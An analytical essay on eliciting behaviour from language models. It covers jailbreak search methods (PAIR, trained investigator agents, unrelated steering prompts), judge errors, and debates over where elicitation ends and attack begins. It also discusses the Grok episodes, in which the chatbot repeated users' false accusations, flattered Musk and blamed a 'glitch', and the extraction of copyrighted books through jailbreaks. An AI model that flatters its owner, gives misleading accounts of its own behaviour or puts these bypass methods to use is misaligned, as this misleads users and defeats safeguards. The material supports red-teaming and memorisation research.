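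A lenient judge is a bigger problem in a search loop, because the loop stops at the first reply the judge accepts. If the judge misses a real jailbreak, the loop tries again, but a false positive ends the search and counts as a success. If a judge wrongly accepted 7% of harmless replies at random, the chance of at least one false success would be 52% after 10 replies and over 99% after 90. In practice the errors aren't random. Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard as their judge and still recorded no successes against Claude 2.1. Judges probably seldom mistake a plain refusal for a jailbreak, so most false positives are likely to be vague or partial replies. A proposer that keeps revising its prompts to improve the score can easily end up eliciting such replies.

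They chose Llama Guard because they considered false positives the more serious error, and because others can run the same open model. The BERT model produced fewer false positives but missed three quarters of the jailbreaks.

More recent studies still rely on imperfect judges. Morasso and colleagues compared some of their judge's scores with those of one human annotator and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the judge and the annotator each counted half the replies as successes, they would agree on about 83% of them. GPT-OSS-120B was also the judge as well as the tested model, so a blind spot in the model could affect both the replies and their scores.

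### Training a model to find prompts

PAIR starts its search from scratch for each request. Li and colleagues instead trained investigator agents, which are language models that take a target output and write prompts likely to produce it. Most of the computation happens during training, and the trained investigator can then handle new targets with little further computation. Their main investigators and the model they tested were all versions of Llama-3.1 8B.

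The training has three stages. The first relies on the fact that getting a reply from a prompt is much easier than finding a prompt that produces a given reply. Li and colleagues collected the tested model's replies to a large set of ordinary prompts, then trained the investigator to predict each prompt from its reply. After this stage, the investigator writes prompts on the right subject, but they rarely produce an exact target.

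The next step is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse examples. The investigator writes several prompts x for a target y, and the better prompt in each pair is the one with the higher p(y | x). Training makes the investigator more likely to write prompts like the better ones.

To stop the investigator from settling on repetition of the target, Li and colleagues repeated DPO several times in the last stage with the reward

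log p(y | x) − λ log q(x | y)

where q(x | y) is the probability that the investigators trained so far would write prompt x for target y. A prompt that they would readily write earns less, so the next investigator has to find another approach. The final system combines the investigators from all the rounds.

An attacker needs only one prompt that works, but an auditor also wants to know in what other ways the output could arise. Li and colleagues' full objective rewards effective prompts, varied prompts and natural wording. When these three terms have equal weight, the ideal investigator samples prompts in proportion to

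p(x) × p(y | x)

The first factor is how probable the prompt is as ordinary text, and the second is how likely it is to produce the target. The investigator then samples from the texts that would typically precede the target, instead of always returning the prompt most likely to produce it.

Variety also improved the best results. In a test with 4,096 strings that the model had produced from web text, the combined investigators had an entropy of 1.43, compared with 0.40 for DPO alone, and their best prompt for each string made that string more probable on average. The table gives success rates for the other targets, with 25 prompts per target.

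| Target | Number of targets | After first stage | Combined investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful strings, exact match | 574 | 2.6% | 97.7% |
| Harmful behaviours | 50 | 42% | 98% |
| Common misconceptions | 3,600 | 81.7% | 85.2% |
| Aberrant behaviours | 3,804 | 75.5% | 80.7% |

For exact harmful strings, nearly all the success came from the later stages. However, the published examples from every round of that training contain the target string and an instruction to reproduce it. In these examples, the reward for variety changed only the wording around the string.

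The misconceptions show the opposite pattern, since the first stage alone reached 82%. Ordinary prompts on the right subject were enough for most of them, at least according to the verifier, which was also Llama-3.1 8B. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts exploited weaknesses in their judges.

Misconceptions and aberrant behaviours had no fixed target string, so Li and colleagues trained one model to write a reply that fits the description, then used an investigator to find a prompt that would produce that reply. Training directly on the verifier's score gave no improvement over the first stage.

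Prompts developed on Llama-3.1 8B transferred well to Llama-3.3 70B, where they elicited 76% of harmful strings and 98% of behaviours, compared with 12% and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The investigator models that wrote them were trained on real user conversations, which may include jailbreaks written by people. When Li and colleagues used synthetic conversations instead, the success rate for behaviours stayed at 100% on Llama-3.1 8B but fell to 0% on Claude. Some of the transfer may therefore have come from human jailbreaks in the training data.

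Later investigators use tools as well as prompts. *AuditBench* (2026) describes an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 that looks for behaviours hidden in other models. Some of its tools sample replies in unusual formats, while others read or change the tested model's internal activations.

### Steering answers with unrelated prompts

A prompt can also steer a model without mentioning the task or the behaviour wanted. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts unrelated to the questions that follow. A language model wrote 24 candidates, and a filter rejected any that used words connected with the subject. The researchers tested the rest on sample questions, kept the best five and had the language model write 24 variations of them. They repeated this for three rounds. The search needs only the tested model's answers. The behaviours are also easy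 to check, because a program can test whether an answer is option A or an even number without a judge.

The table gives the percentage of answers that showed the behaviour with these prompts and with a direct instruction to behave in the same way. The option A figures are for OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and the others are for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

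| Model | Option A: direct | Option A: unrelated | Even: direct | Even: unrelated | Prime: direct | Prime: unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 83.0 | 82.8 | 70.8 | 75.2 | 13.4 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.2 | 81.5 | 66.5 | 68.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 24.4 | 73.7 | 77.9 | 72.6 | 16.9 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.9 | 99.9 | 89.5 | 68.9 | 65.7 | 15.4 |

The evidence is strong for option A. Across three sets of questions and four models, the unrelated prompt beat the direct instruction in 10 of 12 cases, although a few of the differences were tiny. The direct instruction was sometimes easy to beat, since OLMo-3-7B followed it only 24% of the time.

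The results for numbers are much weaker. The unrelated prompts did better than direct instructions only on the two smallest models, and the same was true when the target was a number below 10. Batorski and colleagues don't compare the prompts with how often each model gives even or prime answers anyway. With the unrelated prompts, all four models gave prime answers 14% to 15% of the time, despite their very different sizes. That could be the usual share of prime answers to these problems.

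The prompts were also partly related to the behaviour. For option A, Batorski and colleagues had the generator use themes of being first. When they replaced the text with near-gibberish, Qwen3.5-27B's rate of choosing option A on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 99.7% to 56.7%. The model therefore seems to have responded partly to the prompt's meaning, even though the prompt never included an instruction to choose option A.

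### Compared with token search

Searching for readable prompts usually requires less access to the model than GCG does. PAIR and the search for unrelated prompts need only the model's replies. Training investigator agents also requires the probabilities that the tested model assigns to the target string, because DPO compares them, but it doesn't require the model's gradients. Researchers can then try the finished prompts on closed models.

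The methods also need different resources. PAIR took an average of 34 seconds and less than three cents per success against Vicuna. Training an investigator required a machine with eight data-centre graphics processors, but a much smaller investigator with one billion parameters still obtained 100% of harmful strings and 84% of behaviours from Llama-3.1 8B. The search for unrelated prompts tests up to 96 candidates, each on many questions with known answers.

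Readable prompts are harder to detect than GCG's random-looking text, and they often transfer better. Prompts that PAIR found on Vicuna worked 27% of the time on GPT-4, compared with 4% for GCG, but on GPT-3.5 GCG did slightly better, at 57% against 52%. A researcher can also learn from a readable prompt which approach worked, though the effect of the unrelated prompts, which are also readable, is still largely unexplained.

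Token search is better for exact control because it can make a model produce a chosen string without including that string in the prompt, as ARCA did with the names of senators. The investigators matched almost every harmful string, but in their published examples they did so by putting the words in the prompt.

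## Four views of where elicitation ends and attack begins

An auditor and an attacker can run the same search on the same model, so the method alone doesn't distinguish them. People who judge such cases tend to rely on one of four views. On the security view, any forbidden output that a prompt can reach is a failure. On the added-harm view, an output matters only for what it gives people beyond what they already had. On the authorship view, a forced output belongs to whoever wrote the prompt. On the permission view, whether a search is an attack depends on why someone ran it and who allowed it. Many people combine these views, and a single company's policy can rest on more than one.

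### Any reachable output is a failure

Geiping and colleagues ask whether anyone can confine a large language model, or whether users who can type whatever they like can force it to do anything it is technically capable of doing. They accept that the question may seem academic for the chatbots of early 2024, which only returned text. The worst outcome was that users got information they were not supposed to have, or had a travel company's assistant do their homework. The risk is greater once a model can send emails or control a robot, because an attacker who controls its output can then decide what it does.

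This explains why Geiping and colleagues made Llama-2 produce random digits. On this view, the digits matter as evidence of control, whatever their content. The same kind of search also made the model produce profanity and false claims, which safety training was meant to prevent. Geiping and colleagues use this result to answer a possible objection, that the test with digits worked only because safety training had never covered such strings.

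The view also rests on an imbalance between the two sides. A defender has to stop every attempt, while an attacker needs only one to succeed. Suppose each new prompt has a one in a thousand chance of getting past a safeguard, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success after n attempts is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is 63% after 1,000 attempts and over 99% after 5,000. Real attempts are not independent, since a safeguard that stops one prompt will often stop similar ones. On the other hand, attackers learn from their failures, and others can copy a prompt that worked. A low average success rate is therefore little comfort to a defender whose opponent can keep trying.

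If almost any behaviour can be produced by some prompt, as the proof by Wolf and colleagues suggests, every model fails a test based on reachability alone. A developer who applies that test still doesn't know which failure to fix first. What counts as a failure also depends on what the developer chose to forbid. Geiping and colleagues treat extracting a hidden system prompt as an attack, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes its system prompts and does not try to stop users from extracting them.

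Someone who holds the security view can answer that the view works best as a design rule. If a determined person will eventually obtain any output, the developer should limit what an output can do. For example, a car dealer could require an employee to confirm every refund, so that a chatbot's promise has no effect by itself. This is good advice for models that act on other systems. It helps much less when the text itself is dangerous, because nobody can take back instructions for a weapon once someone has read them. The developer then has to decide which texts matter most, and the security view offers no way to do that.

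### Only what the output adds counts

After making Claude Fable 5 available again, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. The scale offers a way to decide where elicitation becomes attack. It first rates capability gain, which is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. If the gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding counts as informational, however easily the jailbreak got past the safeguards.

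Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in real software. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. Finding it today would add nothing, because the vulnerability is public and every scanner detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, so the difference in severity comes from the available alternatives.

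The main argument for this view is that blocking too much hinders defenders, who need to find vulnerabilities in their software to repair them. If many widely available models can find a vulnerability, blocking one model hinders its honest users and barely slows an attacker. Anthropic therefore wants Fable 5 to find such vulnerabilities, although its safety classifiers still block many of these requests as a precaution. Anthropic aims to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find.

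Capability gain also depends on how useful the output is. If a jailbreak produces many answers and only an expert can tell which ones work, Anthropic lowers the score, because the attacker still needs that expertise. A success rate based on a judge's opinion of the replies does not measure this.

The argument seems especially strong for exact strings. Anyone who sets a string as the target output must already have it, so they learn nothing when a model prints it. For example, AdvBench is a public test set, so anyone can read its harmful strings without a model.

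But an output can add more than information. A refund promise that a customer could have typed themselves might be worth money if it comes from the dealer's own chatbot. Someone who would ignore a web address in a stranger's message might click on it in a model's translation. A sexualised image of a real person harms that person even if other software could have made it. In these cases, the harm depends on who seems to be speaking, who sees the output or whom it depicts.

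The added-harm view can include these effects if "what the output adds" covers borrowed credibility and new victims as well as knowledge, but the view then becomes much harder to apply. A developer can check whether existing scanners detect a vulnerability but has no comparable test for how far readers trust a chatbot. Anthropic's scale covers only cyberattacks, and the classifiers it describes leave out most fraud and scams.

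Comparing each model with everyone else's creates another problem, because one company's careless release reduces the measured gain from jailbreaking all the others. Each developer could then correctly report that its own model adds nothing, even though together they had made dangerous help easy to find. The best defense of this baseline is that a block by one developer would no longer stop anyone. This is fair for a jailbreak found today, but it does not excuse the company that first made the help available, because its model did add something at the time.

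### A forced output belongs to the prompt's author

The authorship view is most convincing when a model copies text that users supply. In August 2026, users of the social network X put text in their own profiles and asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to repeat it word for word. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* reports that Grok's public replies then included a false accusation that Musk had committed a serious crime and a call for his assassination. The users had written all of this text. The replies show that Grok would copy offensive text, but not that it tended to make such claims on its own.

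Grok explained its behaviour as a "prompt-injection glitch", and xAI made no formal statement. A chatbot's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. "Prompt injection" also fits poorly because the profiles contained statements to copy rather than hidden instructions, and users openly asked Grok to repeat them.

OpenAI has used a similar argument about manipulated prompts in its defence against the New York Times's copyright lawsuit, which a later section covers. Musk used it in November 2025, after Grok had been ranking him above famous athletes, scientists and historical figures for about two days. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* quotes his explanation that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into saying absurdly positive things about him.

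Most of the prompts that users posted were plain questions. Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein* describes one user who asked whether Musk or the basketball player LeBron James was fitter. Grok said James had greater athletic ability but rated Musk higher in "holistic fitness", and chose Musk again when the user pressed it to pick one. Others asked whether Musk was smarter than Albert Einstein, or whether he would beat the boxer Mike Tyson in a fight.

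These questions offered Musk as one of two possible answers. Another user asked for only the name of the single greatest person in modern history, and Grok named Musk even though the question had not mentioned him. The Daily Beast's *Musk Makes His Hitler-Loving Chatbot Praise Him as a Handsome Genius* also describes many of the prompts as open-ended. According to The Independent's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok ranks him as world history’s greatest human*, Grok also gave Musk the top place when Washington Post journalists asked, so the evidence does not come only from users' screenshots.

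Musk's explanation fits some of the later prompts better. eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter the Prompt* (2025) cites a Rolling Stone report that users were baiting Grok with increasingly absurd questions. In one reply, Grok said Musk was a better communist than Joseph Stalin. Baiting helps explain why so many ridiculous examples appeared, but it does much less to explain why the answers kept favouring Musk. Even when a comparison is absurd, a chatbot can choose the other person or decline to choose. It is also unclear how often Grok gave sober answers to the same questions, since people mostly share the funny ones.

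One user presented Grok with the claim that population decline had caused the fall of the Roman Empire, once as Musk's opinion and once as Bill Gates's. In the screenshots that Gizmodo describes, Grok agreed with the claim when it was attributed to Musk and rejected it when it was attributed to Gates. A single pair of replies could differ by chance, but the important difference between the prompts was the name, which suggests that something in the model or its instructions favoured Musk.

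In July 2025, xAI had already admitted that Grok 4 sometimes answered open-ended questions by relying on statements from Musk or the company, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports. The company then changed the system prompt, and Willison (2025) quotes a new instruction telling Grok to give its own reasoned perspective. This does not prove that the same fault returned in November, but Engadget notes that the praise began around the time of an update to Grok 4.1 and that Musk never explained how such straightforward questions were adversarial.

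Afterwards, xAI appears to have deleted many of the replies, and Grok became more restrained. When a user asked how Musk compared with everyone else in the world, it placed his intelligence among the top ten minds in history. This change alone is not conclusive, because replies vary from one sample to the next. But if xAI did tone down the answers, they must have depended at least partly on the company's own choices. The evidence does not support Musk's explanation of Grok's replies to the plain questions that started the episode.

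Even when a user clearly asks for a harmful output, the company that built the system may share the blame. In late 2025 and early 2026, users had Grok make sexualised images of real people, including children. Masnick and Bode, of the technology site Techdirt, report that Musk said anyone who did this would "suffer consequences". Police arrested several people, and xAI sued a user over illegal images while facing lawsuits of its own. In November 2026, Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* reported that two state attorneys general were suing several of Musk's companies. If Grok was built to produce nudity, as the lawsuits allege, users did not have to force it, because it was working as designed.

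A defender of the authorship view can accept that the user is responsible for the request and the company for a system that carries it out. A forced output then no longer belongs to the prompt's author alone, but the view still makes a useful distinction, because an output shows less about the model when the prompt supplies more of it.

### Purpose and permission decide

Evaluators often have to do what an attacker would do. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, explains why in its guidelines. People may later retrain or steal the model. Even if they can't, it is hard to put an upper limit on what many users could achieve with clever prompts and tools. An outside evaluator may also suspect that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the test's tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability. An evaluator who tries only a few simple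 prompts can greatly underestimate the model's abilities.

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, cites research in which better elicitation improved performance by as much as training with five to twenty times more compute would. The techniques include better prompts, access to tools such as a command line, and generating several answers and choosing the best. A model could therefore pass a weak test even though skilled users can get much better performance from it than the test measured.

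METR distinguishes "spurious" failures, which are easy to fix and are weak evidence about a model's ability, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. It classifies ethical refusals as spurious because a small amount of further training would probably remove them. The evaluator can fix the problem and rerun the task, patch the failure and continue, or count the run as a success. Capability evaluators therefore treat these refusals as measurement errors, even when a developer regards them as safeguards.

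The guidelines still limit how much help the evaluator may give. A prompt may supply generally useful facts, such as today's date or how the tools work. But if the model fails because it lacks a hint that applies only to one task, METR counts that as a real failure. Evaluators also make their improvements on one set of tasks and measure the result on another. Both rules help keep the evaluator's own knowledge out of the model's score, a concern that supporters of the authorship view would share.

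Some developers are obliged to search hard. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the European Union's AI Code of Practice must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, and their methods must match the abilities of people likely to misuse the model. The AI Security Institute similarly uses elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of skill, subject knowledge and computing power.

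If evaluators and attackers do the same things, something other than their methods must distinguish them. Anthropic makes this point about penetration testing, in which security professionals break into a system with its owner's permission, and separates legitimate from harmful work by who does it and under what authorisation.

A model usually cannot check whether a user is an authorised tester, because anyone can claim to be one in a prompt, and a criminal may type exactly the same request as a professional. Anthropic therefore expects to block this kind of work in Fable 5 for everyone, including honest testers, until it can better restrict access to users it knows to be legitimate.

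Developers can check permission outside the conversation by approving an account, signing a contract with a testing company or giving an evaluator a separate version of the model. This works for large institutions, but journalists and independent researchers often have no such arrangement. The people who exposed Grok's praise of Musk did so by asking a public chatbot questions. A rule that only approved testers may look for failures would discourage such useful work.

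Permission also doesn't make a finding reliable. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* discusses a report by the UK institute on tests of whether models secretly do things people don't want. The report criticised many of these tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. A well-meaning evaluator can keep changing a scenario until a model misbehaves, then mistake a rare reply for a general tendency.

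Better procedures can reduce this risk. The AI Security Institute's protocol calls for a suitable baseline and a pilot study, and its researchers report negative results as well as positive ones. METR suggests that a third party read the transcripts and that another team try to improve on the score. However, METR describes its guidelines as reasoned guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. The guidelines are designed to find the most a model can do, and they do not show how often it would do that in ordinary use.

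### The same verdict for different reasons

The four views often lead to similar judgments of a case, but for different reasons. The table applies them to four examples.

| Case | Security view | Added-harm view | Authorship view | Permission view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 produces random digits | No broken rule, but evidence of weak control | Nothing added | The researchers' output | Legitimate research on an open model |
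| A customer forces a refund promise | Failure | Apparent consent from the dealer | The customer's words | Attack, unless the dealer hired the customer as a tester |
| Grok repeats a user's profile | Failure, if xAI forbids such text | A wider audience and Grok's name | The user's words | Misuse, if the user meant to spread the claim |
| Grok praises Musk after a plain question | Failure, if xAI forbids flattery | False claims that may seem impartial | Mainly xAI's output | Ordinary use |

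Under all four views, getting the chatbot to promise a refund is an attack if the customer wants to cheat the dealer, but the practical advice differs. Under the security view, the dealer would limit what a chatbot's promise can do. Under the added-harm view, that limit matters only if somebody could profit from the promise. The authorship view gives the dealer a reason not to honour the promise, and the permission view supports hiring testers to find the problem before a customer does.

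The four views can also stop agreeing when one fact changes. Suppose a developer hires a tester, who asks an unreleased model in plain words for a way to break into some widely used software. The model finds a vulnerability that no other tool can find. On all four views, the developer should deal with this before release.

Under the added-harm view, the developer no longer has a reason to act if every scanner already detects the hole. Under the authorship view, the answer would be the tester's own if the tester had pasted a description of the hole into the prompt. Under the permission view, the search would be an attack if nobody had authorised it, although the developer would still need to know about the result. Under the security view, none of these changes matters as long as the developer had forbidden the output.

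### Four questions behind the disagreement

The first question is where the output came from. When Grok repeated the profiles, users had supplied all the words, but when they asked it about the greatest person in modern history, they supplied no name. Optimised prompts are harder to classify because the target string may not appear in the prompt, even though a program found the prompt by searching for text that would produce that string.

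People also disagree about whether a forced output needs to predict how a model behaves in ordinary use. Those who take the security view say it doesn't, because attackers do not behave like ordinary users. But prediction is essential for anyone who wants to know whether Grok is biased, since biased answers to plain questions reach people who were not looking for them. Testing for that bias requires many replies to ordinary prompts rather than a single striking transcript.

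No test of the model can show who permitted the search, because permission depends on agreements between people. Permission matters when judging the person who searched, but it does not change what the model can produce. A stranger with the same access could find the same prompt as an authorised tester.

How much an output adds depends on what is already available without the model, so it changes as other tools improve. It also depends on who receives the output. A clear explanation of a known vulnerability may add nothing for an expert but save a novice weeks of work.

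## Did the output come from the model or from the prompt?

Geiping and colleagues used a 256-token prompt to make Llama-2 produce a random number that it could not have learned in training. The search program had the number as its target, and the optimised tokens passed it to the model in a form that people can't read. If the same kind of search makes a model produce a sentence from a novel, the prompt may have supplied the sentence in the same way. But the model may also have memorised the sentence, storing it in some form in its weights. The output is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the output alone where the text came from.

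### How far a short prompt can steer a model

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, treat prompting as a problem in control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system with an input signal. The system here is a language model with some fixed text x₀ in front of it. The person steering it may put up to k tokens of their own, u, before that text. The reachable set contains every output that some choice of u can produce:

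R_k(x₀) = { y : for some u of at most k tokens, the model continues u + x₀ with y }

The model uses greedy decoding, so each prompt has exactly one output. The definition allows u to contain the target itself.

To find out how large this set is, Bhargava and colleagues took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for prompts that would make the model continue with one chosen token. They used their own search method for prompts of up to three tokens and GCG for longer ones. With prompts of at most ten tokens, they got the model to output the passage's true next token over 97% of the time on all three models they tested, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They also targeted each of the 75 tokens to which the model assigned the highest probability, and found working prompts for at least 85% of them.

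Those targets were fairly easy, since a language model already tends to give the true next token a high probability. In a harder test on Falcon-7b, the researchers drew targets evenly from the whole vocabulary, so most were very unlikely under the model. They reached 46% of the targets. Among those, the unlikely tokens did not need noticeably longer prompts than the likely ones, and in some cases a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely continuations the most likely.

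The other 54% may also be reachable with prompts that the search missed. Bhargava and colleagues do prove a limit for a single self-attention layer, the part of the network where tokens exchange information. Let d be the size of the fixed text's contribution that points away from the desired output at some position. No prompt of k tokens can produce that output if

d > kγ

where γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum size of the vectors that represent the prompt. Each extra token of prompt therefore raises the limit. A whole model has many such layers, so the theorem doesn't identify which tokens are out of reach in practice.

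One-word outputs are very weak evidence about a model, because someone who searched for a prompt that makes it answer "yes" or give a particular name could probably have found one for many other answers too.

Under greedy decoding, short prompts can produce only a small fraction of all longer outputs. Each prompt produces one output, so with a vocabulary of V tokens, the Vᵏ prompts of k tokens can produce at most Vᵏ of the Vⁿ strings of n tokens. If V is 32,000, ten-token prompts can produce at most one in 32,000 of all eleven-token strings, and about one in a billion of all twelve-token strings. So if a short prompt produces a much longer text that someone chose in advance, the prompt probably didn't supply all of it.

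### Outputs longer than their prompts

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, use this idea to measure memorisation. Their adversarial compression ratio (ACR) divides the length of an output y by the length of x*, the shortest prompt that makes the model M produce y exactly:

ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|

They say a model has memorised a training text if the ratio is above a threshold, which they set at 1 in their experiments.

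Suppose a 6-token prompt makes a model produce a 60-token passage, a ratio of 60/6 = 10. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry at most about 15 bits of information, so the whole prompt can carry at most about 90. If a model that had never seen the passage would give each token in it a probability of about one in eight, specifying the passage would take about 3 bits per token, or 180 bits in total. The prompt can supply at most about half of that, so the rest must come from the model's weights.

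Suppose a 256-token prompt makes the model produce 20 random digits, with one token per digit. The ratio of output tokens to prompt tokens is 20/256, or about 0.08. Twenty random digits contain about 66 bits of information, and the prompt can carry over 3,800 bits, more than enough to specify every digit. The output is therefore no evidence of memorisation. The actual test with Llama-2 used 15 digits, which gives a ratio of about 0.06.

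Schwarzschild and colleagues estimate x* with repeated GCG searches. Their program starts with a five-token prompt. When it finds a prompt that works, it tries again with one token fewer, and when it fails, it adds five tokens and searches for longer.

They tested this on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model with public training data. By this measure, it had memorised 47% of a set of famous quotations and some sentences from Wikipedia. The program never found a prompt shorter than its target for any of 100 random token strings, or for any of the sentences from Associated Press articles published after the model was trained. The result for random strings follows from the counting argument. The news sentences are a better test because they resemble the model's training data.

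The ratio can also reveal memorised text that a safeguard hides. Schwarzschild and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-chat a system prompt with an instruction not to provide famous quotations. The model then refused even with optimised tokens that had worked before, but a new search found others that worked. All five quotations had ratios above 1, with and without the system prompt. They also tested a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. It no longer answered questions about the books properly, but almost as much of their text was compressible as before.

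### Where the ratio can mislead

The search finds a prompt that works, but it may not be the shortest. The measured ratio can therefore be too low but not too high, and a value below 1 doesn't rule out memorisation. A perfect search could also give a much higher ratio for random digits. There are 10²⁰ strings of 20 digits and about 3 × 10²² prompts of five tokens, so a five-token prompt may exist for a given string. Finding it would give a ratio of 4, even though the model hadn't memorised the string.

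Predictable text causes a similar problem. If each token of the 60-token passage had a probability of one half instead of one in eight, 60 bits would specify the passage, and six tokens could carry them. In an extreme case, a model can count from 1 to 1,000 after a request of a few words. Schwarzschild and colleagues excluded such requests from the scope of their measure, which they designed mainly for creative works. They also tried a stricter threshold, under which a text counted as memorised only if the model could compress it better than an ordinary compression program could. Far fewer texts met this threshold.

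When ChatGPT paraphrased the famous quotations, 11% of the paraphrases still had ratios above 1. Some may have stayed close to the original wording, but the result suggests that a ratio just above 1 is weak evidence.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct counterexample. The same kind of search made Llama 2 13B produce a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky from a prompt shorter than the line itself. It also found a shorter prompt for a statement of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, about three years after the model's release. Llama 2 may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but a ratio above 1 can't establish that if a sentence from after the model's release has one too.

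Researchers should also count the whole prompt. In the published chat example, Schwarzschild and colleagues compress a quotation to two optimised tokens, but they do not count the prompt's ordinary request for a famous quotation. One of the two tokens contains the opening letters of the quotation's first word. The quotation is still longer than the whole prompt, but by much less than the two-token count suggests.

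### Whole books from an opening sentence

The evidence for memorisation is much stronger when a prompt of a few words produces thousands of words of a particular book. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried this on four commercial models in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model the beginning of a book's opening, usually its first sentence or two, and asked it to continue word for word. If the reply contained an unbroken match covering at least 60% of the rest of the opening, they repeatedly asked the model to continue, without supplying any more of the book's text.

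Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a simple jailbreak that submits random variations of the request until one works. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Jailbreak | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes, 258 attempts | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
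| GPT-4.1 | Yes, 5,179 attempts | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |

To calculate the share recovered, Ahmed and colleagues counted only near-verbatim passages with at least 100 matching words in the book's order. This rule probably misses some memorised text, but it makes chance matches extremely unlikely. Even a model that guessed each word correctly half the time would get 100 in a row about once in 10³⁰ tries. The rule also correctly excluded pages that GPT-4.1 wrote with the characters and events of *A Game of Thrones*.

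The jailbreak could not have supplied the book either. It got past a refusal, but the text came from the model. The random variations changed only the instruction, and choosing one reply out of 258 conveys at most about 8 bits. Even choosing one of the 5,179 attempts on GPT-4.1 conveys less than 13 bits, which is less than a single token can carry.

*Harry Potter* was one of the most successful cases. Most attempts on the eleven books in copyright recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced at least 94% of four books, two of which, *Harry Potter* and *1984*, are still in copyright in the United States. The figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they have memorised, because the researchers used different settings for each model and mostly report its best run. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues recovered more by restarting at each chapter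 and retrying after refusals, but each restart gave the model another sentence from the book.

The control was *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models were trained. The first step failed on every model, as expected. It also failed on every model for *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel in a widely used collection of training texts, so a failure doesn't show that a model never saw a book. The control is rather weak because it used only one new book, which never got past the first step. The length of the matches is much stronger evidence that the text came from the model.

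### The controls that an honest test needs

Shorter outputs need better controls, because a model can often predict a few words of a text it hasn't memorized. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) recommends running the same procedure on text from outside the training data, where any apparent extraction must be a false positive.

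For most models, the easiest source of such text is material published after training. Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical test. They select N control passages that match the candidate in source, format and length, and score every passage by how probable the model finds it under the same kind of prompt. For a candidate s, they calculate

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

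If 4 of 999 controls score at least as high as the candidate, p is 0.005. If the candidate were just another passage the model had never seen, it would rarely score this high. With only 19 controls, p could not fall below 0.05, however high the candidate scored.

The test used Wikipedia passages and OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. Given the beginning of a passage from its training data, the model reproduced the next ten tokens about 7.5% of the time, compared with about 1.8% for new passages. A study without controls would have counted every success on the training passages as memorised, although prediction alone would account for about 24% of them.

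The same comparison can show when the output came from the prompt. Cooper and colleagues asked a chat version of OLMo 2 to repeat 3,000 training texts and 3,000 new ones, and it succeeded equally often with both. The result depends on how well the two sets of texts are matched. A dull news sentence would be a poor control for a famous saying, because sayings may be easier to predict even for a model that has never seen them.

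The test can also detect memorised text that the model would almost never produce. For 50-token passages from books, the threshold for Llama 3.1 70B, set using a new book, was a probability of only 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. A passage with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ would therefore count as memorised, but nobody could obtain it by sampling replies. Cooper and colleagues call text extractable only if there is valid evidence of memorisation and the model is almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

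Another control is to give the same prompt to a model that never saw the text. If that model also produces the text, the prompt or ordinary prediction is enough to explain the output. Such a model is hard to find for well-known books, since most large models have probably trained on them. Optimised prompts often transfer poorly between models, so the researcher should also repeat the whole search on the second model, with the same length limit and computing budget, before concluding that it can't produce the text.

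Finally, a test needs to measure how much information the prompt supplies. In a readable prompt, words shared with the output are easy to find, but the prompt can also reveal names, events and their order. An unreadable prompt may share no words with the output, so the safest estimate is the most information its tokens could carry. If the researcher tried many prompts and compared each reply with the right answer, selecting a prompt this way supplied some information too.

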